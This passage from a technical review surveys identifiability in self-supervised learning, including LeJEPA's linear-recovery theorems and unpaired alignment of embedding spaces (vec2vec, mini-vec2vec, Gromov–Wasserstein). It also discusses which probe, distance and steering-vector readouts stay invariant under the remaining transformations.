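(K q φ′)′ = −λ q φ,

where λ is the speed of decay. For the linear feature φ = z, this becomes K q′ = −λ z q, so the logarithm of q is a constant minus λz²/(2K), which describes a bell curve. With any other distribution, the slowest feature still rises or falls steadily with the latent variable, but not along a straight line.

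The converse rules out exact linear recovery in non-Gaussian worlds, but the departure from a straight line can be small enough for a linear readout to work well. Suppose a lamp moves along a rail in tiny random steps, with its position p between −1 and 1, and turns back at the ends, so that all positions are equally common. Because the rail has ends, this example falls slightly outside the theorem's class, but the same equation applies, and the slowest feature is sin(πp/2). This feature flattens near the ends, but a linear readout of position from it still has an R² of 0.986.

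Gaussian latent variables aren't sufficient either, because the theorem also requires them to change between views in a particular way. Klindt and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to a lamp moving in noisy steps. If the lamp is within one unit of the centre, it switches sides before the next step. Its position can stay Gaussian, but the switching changes which features are most stable between views.

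The variables must also change at similar speeds. Suppose position has a correlation of 0.99 between views and brightness has a correlation of 0.9. The quadratic feature of position then has a correlation of 0.98, so a two-coordinate representation does better by encoding position and its quadratic feature than by encoding position and brightness. Klindt and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that the network replaces the faster variable with a quadratic feature of the slower one. To avoid this, the correlation of the fastest variable must decay less than twice as fast as that of the slowest.

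The converse also depends on constraining only the outputs' means, variances and correlations. Klindt and colleagues show that if h is smooth and invertible and preserves the latent variables' distribution, Gaussian or not, then the best h for nearly identical views is a rigid map. A researcher would have to know that distribution in advance to impose this constraint.

### Imperfect training and violated assumptions

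Training never reaches the exact optimum, but in the Gaussian world a small excess loss guarantees a nearly linear representation. Let δ be the excess of the loss over the best value for the representation's total variance, and let ε measure how far its covariance matrix is from the identity. Klindt and colleagues prove that some orthogonal Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ)).

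Each unit of variance in nonlinear features adds at least 2ρ(1 − ρ) to the excess loss, so the nonlinear part of the representation has a variance of at most D. In the lamp world with ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0, an excess loss of 0.018 gives D = 0.1 and an error of at most 0.11, out of a total variance of 2. With ρ = 0.99, the same excess loss gives D = 0.91, because even nonlinear features hardly change between such similar views. This bound is a better guarantee than a small KL divergence gives for classifiers, but it assumes a Gaussian world, and calculating δ requires the true ρ.

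In simulations that satisfied the assumptions, recovery was almost perfect. Klindt and colleagues varied the number of latent variables from 2 to 4,096 and used an encoder whose architecture matched the process that produced the data. With up to 2,048 variables, a linear readout from the encoder's output had an R² above 0.999, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 from the raw observations. With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch size from 256 to 1,024 examples restored it to 0.999. A version of InfoNCE with a fixed temperature reached only 0.57 to 0.73 with 64 or more variables, which the researchers attribute to the temperature rather than the objective.

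A harder test used images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. When the joint angles followed the Gaussian world, the R² was 0.67 for ρ = 0.3 and 0.95 for ρ of 0.9 or more. When a trained controller moved the arm, the joint angles explained at most half the variance in the representation. A linear readout still recovered the two angles with R² of 0.80 and 0.78 from frames eight steps apart, but from adjacent frames it could not recover the wrist angle at all. The controller's movements violated several assumptions at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of non-Gaussian variables.

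Other experiments relaxed the theorem's remaining assumptions:

- Width: the theorem needs as many outputs as latent variables. With eight latent variables, four outputs recovered about half of the variance (R² of 0.49), and eight recovered nearly all of it (0.99). Up to 16 outputs did no harm there. But in a spiral world with two latent variables, the extra outputs encoded nonlinear functions of them.
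- Prediction: many JEPAs predict the second view's vector from the first instead of matching the two directly. Adding a linear or nonlinear predictor left R² at about 0.99, although a flexible predictor could in principle compensate for a distorted representation.
- Natural images: linear classifiers tried to recognise nine annotated properties of photographs, such as pose, colour and background. Their average accuracy was 0.677 with LeJEPA, and 0.589 and 0.628 with two other methods trained on the same images. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had far more training data, reached 0.656 and 0.645. A network with random weights scored 0.545, and guessing gives 0.5.

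The comparison on natural images is weaker evidence than the simulations. For the other methods, the researchers kept only the 64 of 768 directions with the largest variance, which may have removed useful information. An accuracy of 0.677 shows that some information is linearly readable, but it doesn't establish that the representation is a rotation of the true variables.

### From a rotation to single variables

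LeJEPA's guarantee depends on the latent variables being Gaussian, so ICA, which needs non-Gaussian variables, cannot be used to find the axes. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) instead try to find the axes from how observations depend on the latent variables.

A latent variable's footprint is the set of observed quantities it affects. Suppose position affects sensors 1 and 2, and brightness affects sensors 2 and 3, for four links in total. If we rotate these two variables by 45 degrees, each new variable generally affects all three sensors, for six links. DSReg keeps the LeJEPA representation fixed and searches for the rotation with the fewest links. In practice, it estimates the dependence around sampled points by local linear regression, then minimises the sum of the absolute slopes, which is easier to optimise than the number of links.

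Zheng and colleagues prove that minimizing the number of links recovers every latent variable up to a signed permutation under two further conditions. No two variables may have the same footprint, although one footprint may contain another. The effects of different variables on the same sensor must also vary differently across scenes, so that no fixed mixture cancels them. The earlier sensors, which measure p + b and b, violate the second condition. The rotated code (p + b)/√2 and (b − p)/√2 has three links to them, the same number as the true variables, because the first sensor depends only on the first rotated variable.

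DSReg can leave two variables mixed with each other if they have the same footprint, though it separates them from the rest. This could matter for ordinary images, because a footprint includes every pixel that a variable affects in any scene. If a lamp can appear anywhere along the rail and lights nothing else, its position and brightness affect the same pixels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world might not produce identical footprints, but they tested only simulated and rendered data. On these data, DSReg recovered single variables about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels, while ICA left them mixed.

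*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses actions instead. In the world it assumes, each of d latent variables depends on the last action, its own independent noise and the previous values of some of the variables. The observation must preserve the whole state. For every state, there must also be 2d + 1 actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. For position and brightness, where d = 2, that means at least five actions.

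The actions serve the same purpose as the environments in the iVAE theorem. The learned variables must be independent given the previous state and the action. For each pair of learned variables, comparing one action with a reference action gives a linear equation for how the true variables depend on that pair. The equation has 2d unknowns, so 2d sufficiently different comparisons force them all to be zero. Each true variable can then depend on only one learned variable.

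The order of the variables and a separate invertible distortion of each one remain undetermined. This allows more transformations than DSReg's signed permutations, but the latent variables need not be Gaussian. If the noise is Gaussian, however, some actions must change how predictable the outcome is. Shifting only the average outcome is not enough, because one half of each comparison depends only on the variance.

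In simulations by Liu and colleagues, the average rank correlation between matched true and learned variables rose from 0.86 with five actions to 0.96 with 50. Removing parts of the observation lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.53. Their method also separated the variables better than two other JEPAs in four visual control tasks. In one task, a comparison model kept almost all the information about the state but mixed the variables. A nonlinear decoder recovered the state from that model with an R² of 0.989, but its matched correlation was only 0.485.

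| Result | Main assumptions | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, sphere | Evenly spread latent vectors; partners vary equally in all directions | Orthogonal maps, common scale |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, box | Evenly spread latent variables; a known non-Euclidean distance between partners | Order, signs, scale |
| Klindt and colleagues | Independent Gaussian variables; linear change at one speed | Orthogonal maps |
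| Zheng and colleagues | The same Gaussian world; different footprints; no cancellation | Signed permutations |
| Liu and colleagues | Lossless observations; at least 2d + 1 sufficiently different actions | Order, a separate distortion of each variable |

### Can these assumptions be checked on natural data?

The true latent variables of natural photographs are unknown, so Zimmermann and colleagues could not measure how well a model recovered them. They instead rendered a set of images with known variables. Klindt and colleagues argue that many important variables are sums of small effects, which tend towards a Gaussian distribution, but concede that observations alone cannot establish whether the latent variables are Gaussian.

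The Gaussian assumption is hard to test partly because a variable's distribution depends on its scale. Brightness might be skewed in watts but bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the generator can include the conversion between the two. The assumption becomes testable only in combination with the one about how the variables change. Together, they require some set of coordinates in which the variables are independent Gaussians and change linearly, all at the same speed and with constant noise.

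Common training pairs make this doubtful. Two crops of a photograph may show a bird in different places, but the species stays the same. Position and species change at very different speeds, and species isn't a continuous variable. Robots offer better conditions because an experimenter can choose varied actions. However, Liu and colleagues' requirement applies to the true variables, which remain hidden.

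If the world is Gaussian, the vectors of the two views must be jointly Gaussian at the optimum, with the same correlation in every direction and no correlation between different coordinates. Researchers could test this, but on ImageNet Klindt and colleagues measured only how Gaussian the vectors of single images were. The distance of LeJEPA's vectors from a Gaussian was 0.0049, compared with 0.00003 for a true Gaussian sample of the same size, so the vectors met the training constraint only approximately.

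If pairs failed the joint test, either training had not reached the optimum or the world was not Gaussian in the required sense. If they passed and the representation had lost no information, the world would be Gaussian in the representation's own coordinates. By the theorem, every other optimal representation of the same width would then be a rotation or reflection of it. Separate training runs should agree up to such a transformation, but position and brightness might still be nonlinear functions of those coordinates.

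## Can two representations be matched without paired examples?

Even if two networks' representations differ only by a rotation, we still have to find that rotation. We can find it with ordinary regression if we have enough pairs, each consisting of the two networks' vectors for the same input. Without pairs, we have only two sets of vectors and don't know which vector in one corresponds to which in the other. The two sets may not even come from the same inputs.

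In the lamp world with Gaussian position and brightness, both networks produce round clouds of points, so every rotation aligns the clouds, but only one matches each lamp's point in one network to the same lamp's point in the other. If the clouds were lopsided, with most lamps dim and far to the left, only the correct rotation would align them. Matching without pairs therefore depends on asymmetries in the data. It can fail because no simple map exists, because several maps fit equally well, or because the search doesn't find the right one. More computing can help only in the last case.

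### Translating between text encoders

A text encoder turns a whole passage into one vector, which search engines and other software store in databases. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, asked what someone could do with a stolen database of such vectors, without the texts or the encoder. Their method, vec2vec, translates the vectors into the space of an encoder that the thief does have. It trains networks that carry vectors from either encoder into a shared space and out again, with four requirements:

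- Translated vectors must look like real ones to another network trained to tell them apart, and so must the two encoders' vectors in the shared space.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back must return almost unchanged.
- So must a vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back.
- Inner products between vectors must stay the same after translation.

For one pair of encoders, the translation found the right text 91 percent of the time. Removing any one of the inner-product requirement, the round-trip translation requirement, or the comparison in the shared space reduced this to zero.

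Guy Dar suspected that the translation was much simpler. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, looks for a map that is orthogonal or close to it:

1. Subtract the average vector from each cloud and scale all vectors to length 1.
2. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters, and match the clusters so that similarities between cluster centres agree as well as possible. Repeat this 30 times.
3. Describe every vector by its similarities to the matched centres. Pair each vector in the first cloud with the average of the 50 vectors in the second whose descriptions are most similar.
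4. Fit an orthogonal map to these provisional pairs, apply it, find new neighbours and fit again.

Both studies used the same five encoders, whose vectors have 768 coordinates. They trained their translators on passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers, and gave each encoder different passages. They then translated the vectors of 8,192 new passages and counted how often the vector nearest to each translation in the other space belonged to the same passage. Jha and colleagues also tested their translators on medical records and on CLIP, an encoder trained to match captions with images.

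| Test | Directed pairs | vec2vec | No translation | mini-vec2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders built on the same network | 6 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Encoders built on different networks | 14 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Medical records, same network | 6 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 | – |
| Medical records, different networks | 14 | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 | – |
| From a text encoder to CLIP | 5 | 0.00–0.35 | – | – |
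| From CLIP to a text encoder | 5 | 0.00–0.72 | – | – |

The first row is not evidence for unpaired matching, because the vectors already match before translation. All three encoders build on the language model BERT, so they probably inherited the same axes. The second row does test unpaired matching, and both methods pass.

vec2vec's results come from the best of several training runs. When Jha and colleagues ran 15 random starts for a fixed time, 14 reached 80 percent accuracy for a pair of related encoders, but only 3 did for an unrelated pair. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over runs instead. It measures the share of wrong candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the right one does, which is 0 for perfect matching and 0.5 for guessing. On Natural Questions, the average was 0.41 for vec2vec and 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec.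 An average is fairer because, without paired examples, nobody can check which run gave the best matches.

The contrast means that vec2vec usually fails because of its search. A good map exists and is close to a rotation. Dar's method finds it in under ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. Even Dar's search sometimes settled on a worse solution, with about 90 percent accuracy, for one pair of encoders, GTR and GTE. Schnaus and colleagues used that pair to compare ways of starting the search. Matching the distances between individual vectors from a random start gave a result close to guessing (0.455). Matching cluster centres with a stronger solver gave 0.000.

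But high accuracy doesn't mean that the spaces coincide. After Dar's final step, the average cosine between a translated vector and its true counterpart was only 0.49 to 0.71. This is enough to pick the right passage out of 8,192, because unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions usually have cosines near zero, but much of each translated vector still differs from its counterpart.

### A distance that different models share

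These methods assume that inner products or distances between vectors are roughly the same in both models. Models trained with similar losses may satisfy this assumption, but others need not. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a distance that is a property of the data.

They assume that, apart from a little noise, the data fill a smooth, connected surface M of finite extent, possibly with many dimensions. Each model gives every point of M its own code, and different points get different codes. Let f_a and f_b be the maps from the two models' codes to the data. As in Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem, the map from the first model's codes to the second's is

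A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a.

A exists under these assumptions, but we cannot compute it this way without knowing which codes belong to the same data point.

To find the pullback distance between two codes, we add up how much the corresponding picture changes along each path between them and take the smallest total. Suppose a lamp's position p runs from 1 to 3, and each unit of movement changes the picture by one unit. One model encodes the position as p and the other as p², so lamps at 1, 2 and 3 have codes 1, 2 and 3 in the first model and 1, 4 and 9 in the second. The ordinary distances between neighbouring codes are 1 and 1 in the first model but 3 and 5 in the second. The pullback distances are 1 and 1 in both, because the pictures are the same.

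Any candidate for A must preserve these distances and map the first model's distribution of codes onto the second's. If all positions are equally common, two maps meet both conditions. One sends z to z², which is correct, and the other sends z to (4 − z)², which gives each lamp the code of its mirror image. If lamps stand on the right more often than on the left, only the correct map meets both conditions.

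Syrota and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Let T be any map between the codes that preserves distances and distribution. Start from a data point, take its code in the first model, apply T, and return to the data through the second model. This round trip,

S = f_b ∘ T ∘ f_a⁻¹,

is a map from M to itself. Each of its three steps preserves distances and distribution, so S does too. Such an S is a symmetry of the data, also called an automorphism. Solving for T gives T = f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f_a, so every candidate map comes from one symmetry, and every symmetry gives a candidate. A is therefore the only candidate exactly when the data have no symmetry except the identity, which leaves every point where it is.

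### From every rotation to none

Suppose the data lie on an ordinary sphere, and the second model applies an unknown rotation R to every point. The number of maps that fit as well as R depends on how symmetrically the data are distributed.

| Distribution on the sphere | Symmetries that remain |
|---|---|
| Uniform | All rotations and reflections |
| One bump, where data are more common | Rotations about the axis through the bump, and reflections in planes containing that axis |
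| Two bumps of different sizes, the second off that axis | One reflection, in the plane through both bumps and the sphere's centre |
| Three bumps of different sizes, the third off that plane | None |

Syrota and colleagues prove a similar result for any surface of the kind they assume. An arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove all its symmetries, because a small bump at one point rules out every symmetry that would move that point to a place without a bump. Once none are left, a sufficiently small change cannot create one. Exact symmetry is therefore exceptional, but a distribution can be so close to symmetric that no realistic sample would reveal the difference.

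To find the map from samples, Syrota and colleagues use Gromov–Wasserstein matching, which compares distances within one cloud with distances within the other. If both clouds contain the same number of points, it looks for the pairing π that minimises

L(π) = Σ (d_a(i, j) − d_b(π(i), π(j)))²,

where the sum runs over pairs of points. For lamps at positions 1, 2 and 4, the distances are 1, 2 and 3. Only the right pairing gives L = 0, and exchanging the first and last lamps gives 2, if we count each pair once. For lamps at 1, 2 and 3, that exchange also gives 0. When the clouds come from different inputs, no pairing is exact. The method then spreads each point's weight over several partners, and the best solution approaches A as the samples grow, provided that the data have no symmetry.

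In experiments on the sphere, the researchers drew separate samples for the two models and recovered R to within 5 degrees when the distribution was a mixture of three bumps. With one bump or none, the error stayed large however many points they used. They then gave both models the same points in shuffled order and recovered R exactly, even when the distribution was uniform. This works because two pairs of random points are almost never the same distance apart, so even a sample from a uniform distribution is irregular.

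A unique solution can still be hard to find, because the search has many false optima. With three unequal bumps and up to 256 selected points, ordinary Gromov–Wasserstein matching ended more than 90 degrees from R in four to eight of ten runs. Syrota and colleagues begin with an easier problem that has no false optima. They compute the distribution of each point's distances to all other points, and match points with similar distributions. They then shift gradually to the full problem. With this method and at least eight selected points, no run ended more than 90 degrees from R.

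### Digits, faces and lung cells

Syrota and colleagues built a method on this theory, Neural Gromov–Monge Alignment (NGMA), and tested it on pairs of variational autoencoders. Some had a Gaussian prior and others a prior fitted to the data during training. The researchers aligned each pair using separate sets of images, then counted how often the alignment matched a test image's code in one model to the same image's code in the other. The test sets had about 10,000 images for the first two datasets and 20,000 for the third. The best competing method in each row below is that of Schnaus and colleagues, which looks for an orthogonal map.

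| Images | Priors | NGMA | Best rival without pairs or labels | Best rigid map, fitted to true pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Both Gaussian | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Handwritten digits | Different | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.512 |
| Clothing | Both Gaussian | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.782 |
| Clothing | Different | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Faces | Different | 0.818 | 0.757 | 0.990 |

For digits and clothing, no rotation aligns the representations of models with different priors. Even a rigid map fitted to the true pairs fails, so searching for a better rotation wouldn't help. Pullback distances still correlate above 0.97 between the models, compared with 0.71 and 0.61 for ordinary distances.

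A near-symmetry in the data can lead to a wrong match, as it did with the faces. Flipping portraits from left to right barely changes their distribution. Over all choices of prior, NGMA succeeded on 28 of 35 attempts, and in the other seven it matched faces with their mirror images. These seven maps were right 87 to 99 percent of the time when tested against the mirrored faces, but at most 11 percent of the time when tested against the true ones. A close fit between two clouds therefore doesn't establish that the match is right.

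The two models don't need to share training data. Syrota and colleagues trained models of gene activity on separate sets of human lung cells and aligned the models without paired examples. NGMA found the right cell among 10,000 up to 38 percent of the time, and a cell of the right type about 90 percent of the time.

These successes depend on strong assumptions. No model may give two data points the same code, which rules out classifiers that discard details. NGMA also requires the two spaces to have the same number of coordinates, although developers choose that number freely. The user must be able to compute how the data change with each code, so an attacker who has only a list of vectors could not use the method. Both models must also describe the same kind of data with the same measure of change, which for the images was the difference between pixels. Pictures and captions share no such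 measure, and text fits a smooth surface poorly because it consists of discrete symbols.

### Nine colours on a ring

Experimenters can also create a symmetry by choosing regular inputs. Researchers who compare colour perception sometimes ask two people to judge how similar the colours in the same set are to each other, then match the judgements without using the colours' names. One published set has nine fully saturated hues, evenly spaced around the colour wheel.

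Xu and Kanan (2026) show in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* that this set can make the matching ambiguous. If perceived similarity depends only on the angle between two hues, turning the wheel by one step or reflecting it leaves every dissimilarity unchanged. Combining these moves gives 18 relabellings, including the one that changes nothing. Applying any such relabelling σ before a pairing π only rearranges the terms of the sum in L, so L(π ∘ σ) = L(π). All 18 pairings therefore fit equally well, and the search cannot identify the right one from L.

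To check whether the mismatch came from too little searching, Xu and Kanan increased the number of random starts from 5 to 320. On an artificial ring of colours with a little noise, the average displacement of the colours hardly changed, from 0.638 to 0.623. Nine irregularly placed points with the same noise matched correctly with every number of starts. The ring remained ambiguous for every number of hues from 6 to 72, but varying saturation and brightness removed the ambiguity.

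Human judgements of the same nine colours did match, and the rate of exact recovery rose from 62 to 100 percent as the search grew. People don't perceive the hues as evenly spaced, so rotating the colour wheel noticeably changes the pattern of dissimilarities. Whether evenly spaced hues can be matched therefore depends on how the observer represents them as well as on the colours themselves.

Xu and Kanan then tested 93 representations from 12 vision models. They split the units of each representation into two halves and matched one half's responses to nine colours with the other half's, so the correct match always paired each colour with itself. They called a match catastrophic if it moved at least half the colours more than a quarter of the way across the set.

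| Nine colours shown | Catastrophic matches |
|---|---|
| Published ring | 75.3% |
| Random colours | 15.1% |
| Colours chosen to avoid near-symmetries | 2.2% |

The models, layers and search method were the same in all three cases. Xu and Kanan chose the last set using only standard theories of colour similarity, before they looked at any model. None of the 93 representations had the ring's exact symmetry, but on the ring they were close enough to it that small differences between the two halves could lead the search to a wrong match. The better colours raised the share of completely correct matches from 8.6 percent to only 52.7 percent. Many of the remaining errors are therefore small.

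The choice of colours also affected how similar the models looked. The median difference between two representations, measured as 1 minus the rank correlation of their dissimilarities, was 0.555 on the ring and 0.101 on the better set. Xu and Kanan attribute much of the apparent disagreement between models to instability within each model, since even two halves of one representation often failed to match on the ring.

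### Useful symmetry in the training loss

Contrastive losses push vectors towards a uniform distribution on a sphere, and LeJEPA pushes them towards an isotropic Gaussian. Under the earlier assumptions, this helps a model recover the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection. But these distributions are the worst possible for unpaired matching, because every rotation leaves them unchanged.

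Both statements are true because they concern different steps. The loss removes distortions, so two models trained this way differ only by an orthogonal map Q. The other step is finding Q. Paired examples would determine it, but we can learn nothing about Q from two perfectly round clouds of representations of different inputs. As Syrota and colleagues point out, the symmetry that gives the models a shared geometry also makes the correct map indistinguishable from any rotation of it.

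The data may still contain the missing information. Suppose position and brightness are independent standard Gaussians, and moving the lamp by one unit changes the picture twice as much as brightening it by one unit. The pullback distance between two lamp settings is then √(4Δp² + Δb²), where Δp and Δb are the differences in position and brightness. A step of 1 in position has length 2. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a step of 0.71 in each variable, with length 1.58, so the rotation changes the pullback distance even though it preserves the Gaussian cloud. Only sign changes preserve both, which leaves four candidates instead of infinitely many rotations. The theorem doesn't quite cover this example because a Gaussian is unbounded, but the argument is the same. LeJEPA has no decoder from which to compute these distances, so a researcher would have to estimate them from how the encoder responds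 to small changes in the picture.

In practice, training doesn't make the clouds of vectors perfectly round. LeJEPA's vectors on ImageNet, for example, kept some asymmetry. Matching can use this asymmetry, but less of it remains when a model meets its training target more closely.

### Why text can be matched anyway

Text embeddings are far from uniform, even though many text encoders use contrastive losses, which we might expect to make their clouds too symmetric for vec2vec. Dar reports that the average vector accounts for about 30 to 70 percent of a typical vector's length; it would be zero for a uniform distribution on a sphere. Like the single bump in the sphere example, this offset rules out most rotations but not those about its own axis.

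The offset cannot be the whole explanation, because mini-vec2vec subtracts it and still succeeds. Clusters of related texts remain after the subtraction. Some topics are more common than others, and some pairs of topics are much closer together, which helps distinguish the correct map from others. If medicine is close to biology and far from football in both spaces, a map that exchanges biology and football will not fit.

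Twenty cluster centres can fix at most 20 of the 768 directions, so a single clustering leaves most of them undetermined. Repeated clusterings add some information, and Dar's later steps use the neighbours of individual passages. With these additions, the average cosine between translated and true vectors rises from 0.22–0.44 after the first map to 0.49–0.71 at the end. Separate runs ended with nearly identical cosines, which suggests that no near-symmetry like that of the mirrored faces interferes, though nobody has shown directly that text embeddings have no such symmetry.

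Matching also requires the encoders to represent the same texts as similar, and the two samples to come from similar texts. In these experiments, both samples came from Natural Questions. The poor results on medical records show how much vec2vec depends on its training texts. For the BERT-based encoders GTE and E5, searching with untranslated vectors found the right record 98 percent of the time, but searching with translated ones found it only 54 to 60 percent of the time. The two encoders therefore still represent medical text similarly, but the learned translation works much less well on it. The CLIP results are harder to interpret because CLIP's captions, training and number of coordinates all differ from those of the other encoders.

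The shared geometry is weaker between images and captions. Schnaus and colleagues combined seven vision models with three language models and searched for an orthogonal map without using any pairs. With their method, GeoWarP, an average of 15.4 percent of the wrong candidates were closer than the right one. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs, the figure was 0.06 percent.

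The match is still well above chance: GeoWarP put 47.4 percent of small photographs into the right one of ten classes by comparing them with the class names, without any labelled images. It also worked, though somewhat less well, when the images and captions came from different datasets, so its success didn't depend only on hidden pairs. This fits the earlier evidence that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but differ in fine detail.

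Schnaus and colleagues could largely predict from CKA where matching would succeed. CKA explained 69 percent of the variation in matching error across pairs of models from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy. But computing CKA requires paired examples, which the method is meant to avoid. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether two spaces are similar enough to match.

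## What can be read out despite the remaining freedom?

Matching two networks without paired examples can fail, and even a good fit may leave a rotation or reflection undetermined. We can still answer questions about a network if the answer is the same in every equivalent solution. Other questions require knowing the exact map between the networks, and the number of paired examples (anchors) needed to find it depends on which transformations remain possible.

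### Tasks with one answer

Xi and Bloem-Reddy divide a task into two steps. You first choose points in the latent space, usually with the help of some observations, and then turn those points into a result. The task is identifiable if every model that fits the data equally well gives the same result.

A common way to inspect a generative model fails this test. We encode a picture, raise one coordinate of its latent code by a fixed amount, and generate a new picture. Suppose the picture shows a lamp at position 1 with brightness 3, and we raise the first coordinate by 1. With network A's code, (p, b), the new lamp is at position 2 with brightness 3. With B's code, which is A's rotated by 45 degrees, the new lamp is at position 1.71 with brightness 3.71. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that this task has one answer for every picture, coordinate and amount only if equivalent codes differ by at most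 a constant shift.

Suppose we encode two pictures, take the point halfway between their codes, and generate a picture from it. For lamps at (1, 3) and (3, 1), A and B both give a lamp at (2, 2), and so does any model whose code is an invertible linear map of A's. The midpoint task works because we compute the point from the codes of observations, which change along with the coordinates. "The first coordinate plus 1" depends on the choice of axes, which differ between models. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a task is identifiable if the chosen points transform in the same way as the codes and the output stays the same when we transform the model and the points together.

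Not every smooth map preserves midpoints. If a third model's code is (p, b + p²), the two lamps have codes (1, 4) and (3, 10). The midpoint of these codes is (2, 7), which represents a lamp at position 2 with brightness 3, but the midpoint of the lamps' brightnesses is 2.

Some tasks still work even if each variable is distorted separately. One method for finding causes fits a model with independent latent variables, then tests whether an observed quantity is independent of one of them. Distorting each variable separately can't create or remove independence, so the test result stays the same. Mixing the variables can change the result. For example, if a sensor measures p, and p and b are independent, then the sensor is independent of one of A's two coordinates but of neither of B's.

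The table applies the rule to common readouts. "Yes" means that no map in the class changes the answer.

| Readout | Signed permutations | Orthogonal maps | Invertible linear maps | Smooth invertible maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, if later layers compensate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether two inputs have different codes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a linear boundary separates two classes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
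| Which input lies halfway between two others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distances after whitening | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary distances and nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Angle between two concept directions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whether a single unit encodes a variable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Activation of the unit listed first | No | No | No | No |
| Output of a probe copied from another network | No | No | No | No |

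### Probes and angles

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Copying its weights to another network generally fails, but we can transform the weights along with the code, as with a language model's unembeddings. If the new code is Af(x), replacing the probe w with A⁻ᵀw keeps its output the same. For the earlier shear, which turns (p, b) into (p + b, b), the position probe (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), which still recovers p exactly. A researcher who fitted a new probe to enough labelled lamps would find these same weights.

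The same shear changes the angle between two concepts, but not the product of a probe and a change in the code, because their transformations cancel. Brightening the lamp by one unit changes the sheared code by (1, 1), and the position probe's response is (1, −1)·(1, 1) = 0, as in the original code. We can therefore still ask whether a change in brightness affects the readout of position.

Whitening is another way to define an angle that linear maps don't change, but the angle depends on the data. If position and brightness are uncorrelated, their directions are at 90 degrees after whitening. If they have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the angle is 120 degrees. Two researchers who whiten the same layer with different collections of text can therefore get different angles.

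### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

Marconato and colleagues asked which linear patterns in one language model must also appear in every other model with the same predictions. Their main example is a relation between a text and a question about it. Let s be a text, q a question such as "Is the text written in English?", and sq the text followed by the question. The model represents the question linearly if a single matrix A_q and vector a_q give

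f(sq) = A_q f(s) + a_q

for every text s. The embedding of the text alone then already contains what the model needs to answer, in a form that a linear map can extract.

Suppose a second model makes the same predictions and the labels are diverse enough, so that f = Mf′ for some invertible matrix M. Substituting Mf′ for f and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

f′(sq) = (M⁻¹A_qM) f′(s) + M⁻¹a_q.

The second model therefore also represents the question linearly, though with a different matrix. The argument also works in reverse, so either all the equivalent models represent the question linearly or none do. If the embeddings vary in every direction, the rank and eigenvalues of A_q do not depend on the coordinates, although its entries do.

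When question q follows text s, the logit of the reply "yes" is f(sq)·g(yes), which equals f(s)·(A_qᵀg(yes)) plus a constant, so the vector A_qᵀg(yes) is a linear probe on the text's own embedding. Finding it takes only the model's embeddings with and without the question, and no human labels. But the probe predicts the model's reply, whether or not that reply is true.

If the labels are not diverse enough, the result holds only for patterns in the part of the embedding that affects the logits, since the rest can differ freely. The same limit applies to parallel differences between unembeddings. For example, the difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest", in the part that affects the logits, exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is the same multiple of the second pair's log ratio after every text.

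Researchers often see such parallels in plots of the directions with the largest variance. Marconato and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee this, because it allows large distortions in the irrelevant part, which would dominate those plots and hide the pattern. Either the labels are diverse enough in practice to rule out these distortions, or something else in training prevents them.

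The theorem also requires identical predictions, so the all-or-none result doesn't apply to two language models merely because their losses are similar. In the bird experiment of Nielsen and colleagues, for example, the student trained with the KL divergence lost almost all of its teacher's linearly readable attributes.

### Many steering vectors with similar effects

Researchers also use directions to change a model's behaviour, by adding a steering vector v to a layer's activations h. This gives h + αv, where α sets the strength. To find a steering vector for formality, they can average the difference in activations between formal and informal prompts. Even if adding v makes the model's text more formal, v may not be the model's own direction for formality.

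*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that a steering vector's effect on the output does not identify it uniquely. Adding a small multiple αv of a steering vector v to the activations shifts the logits by about αJv, where the matrix J contains the slope of each logit with respect to each activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have about the same effect. Suppose a layer has three units and the later layers use only twice the first activation plus the second. Adding (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (3, −4, 0) or (1, 0, 5) then raises the output by 2. This ambiguity arises within a single network whose coordinates we know exactly, so aligning networks cannot remove it.

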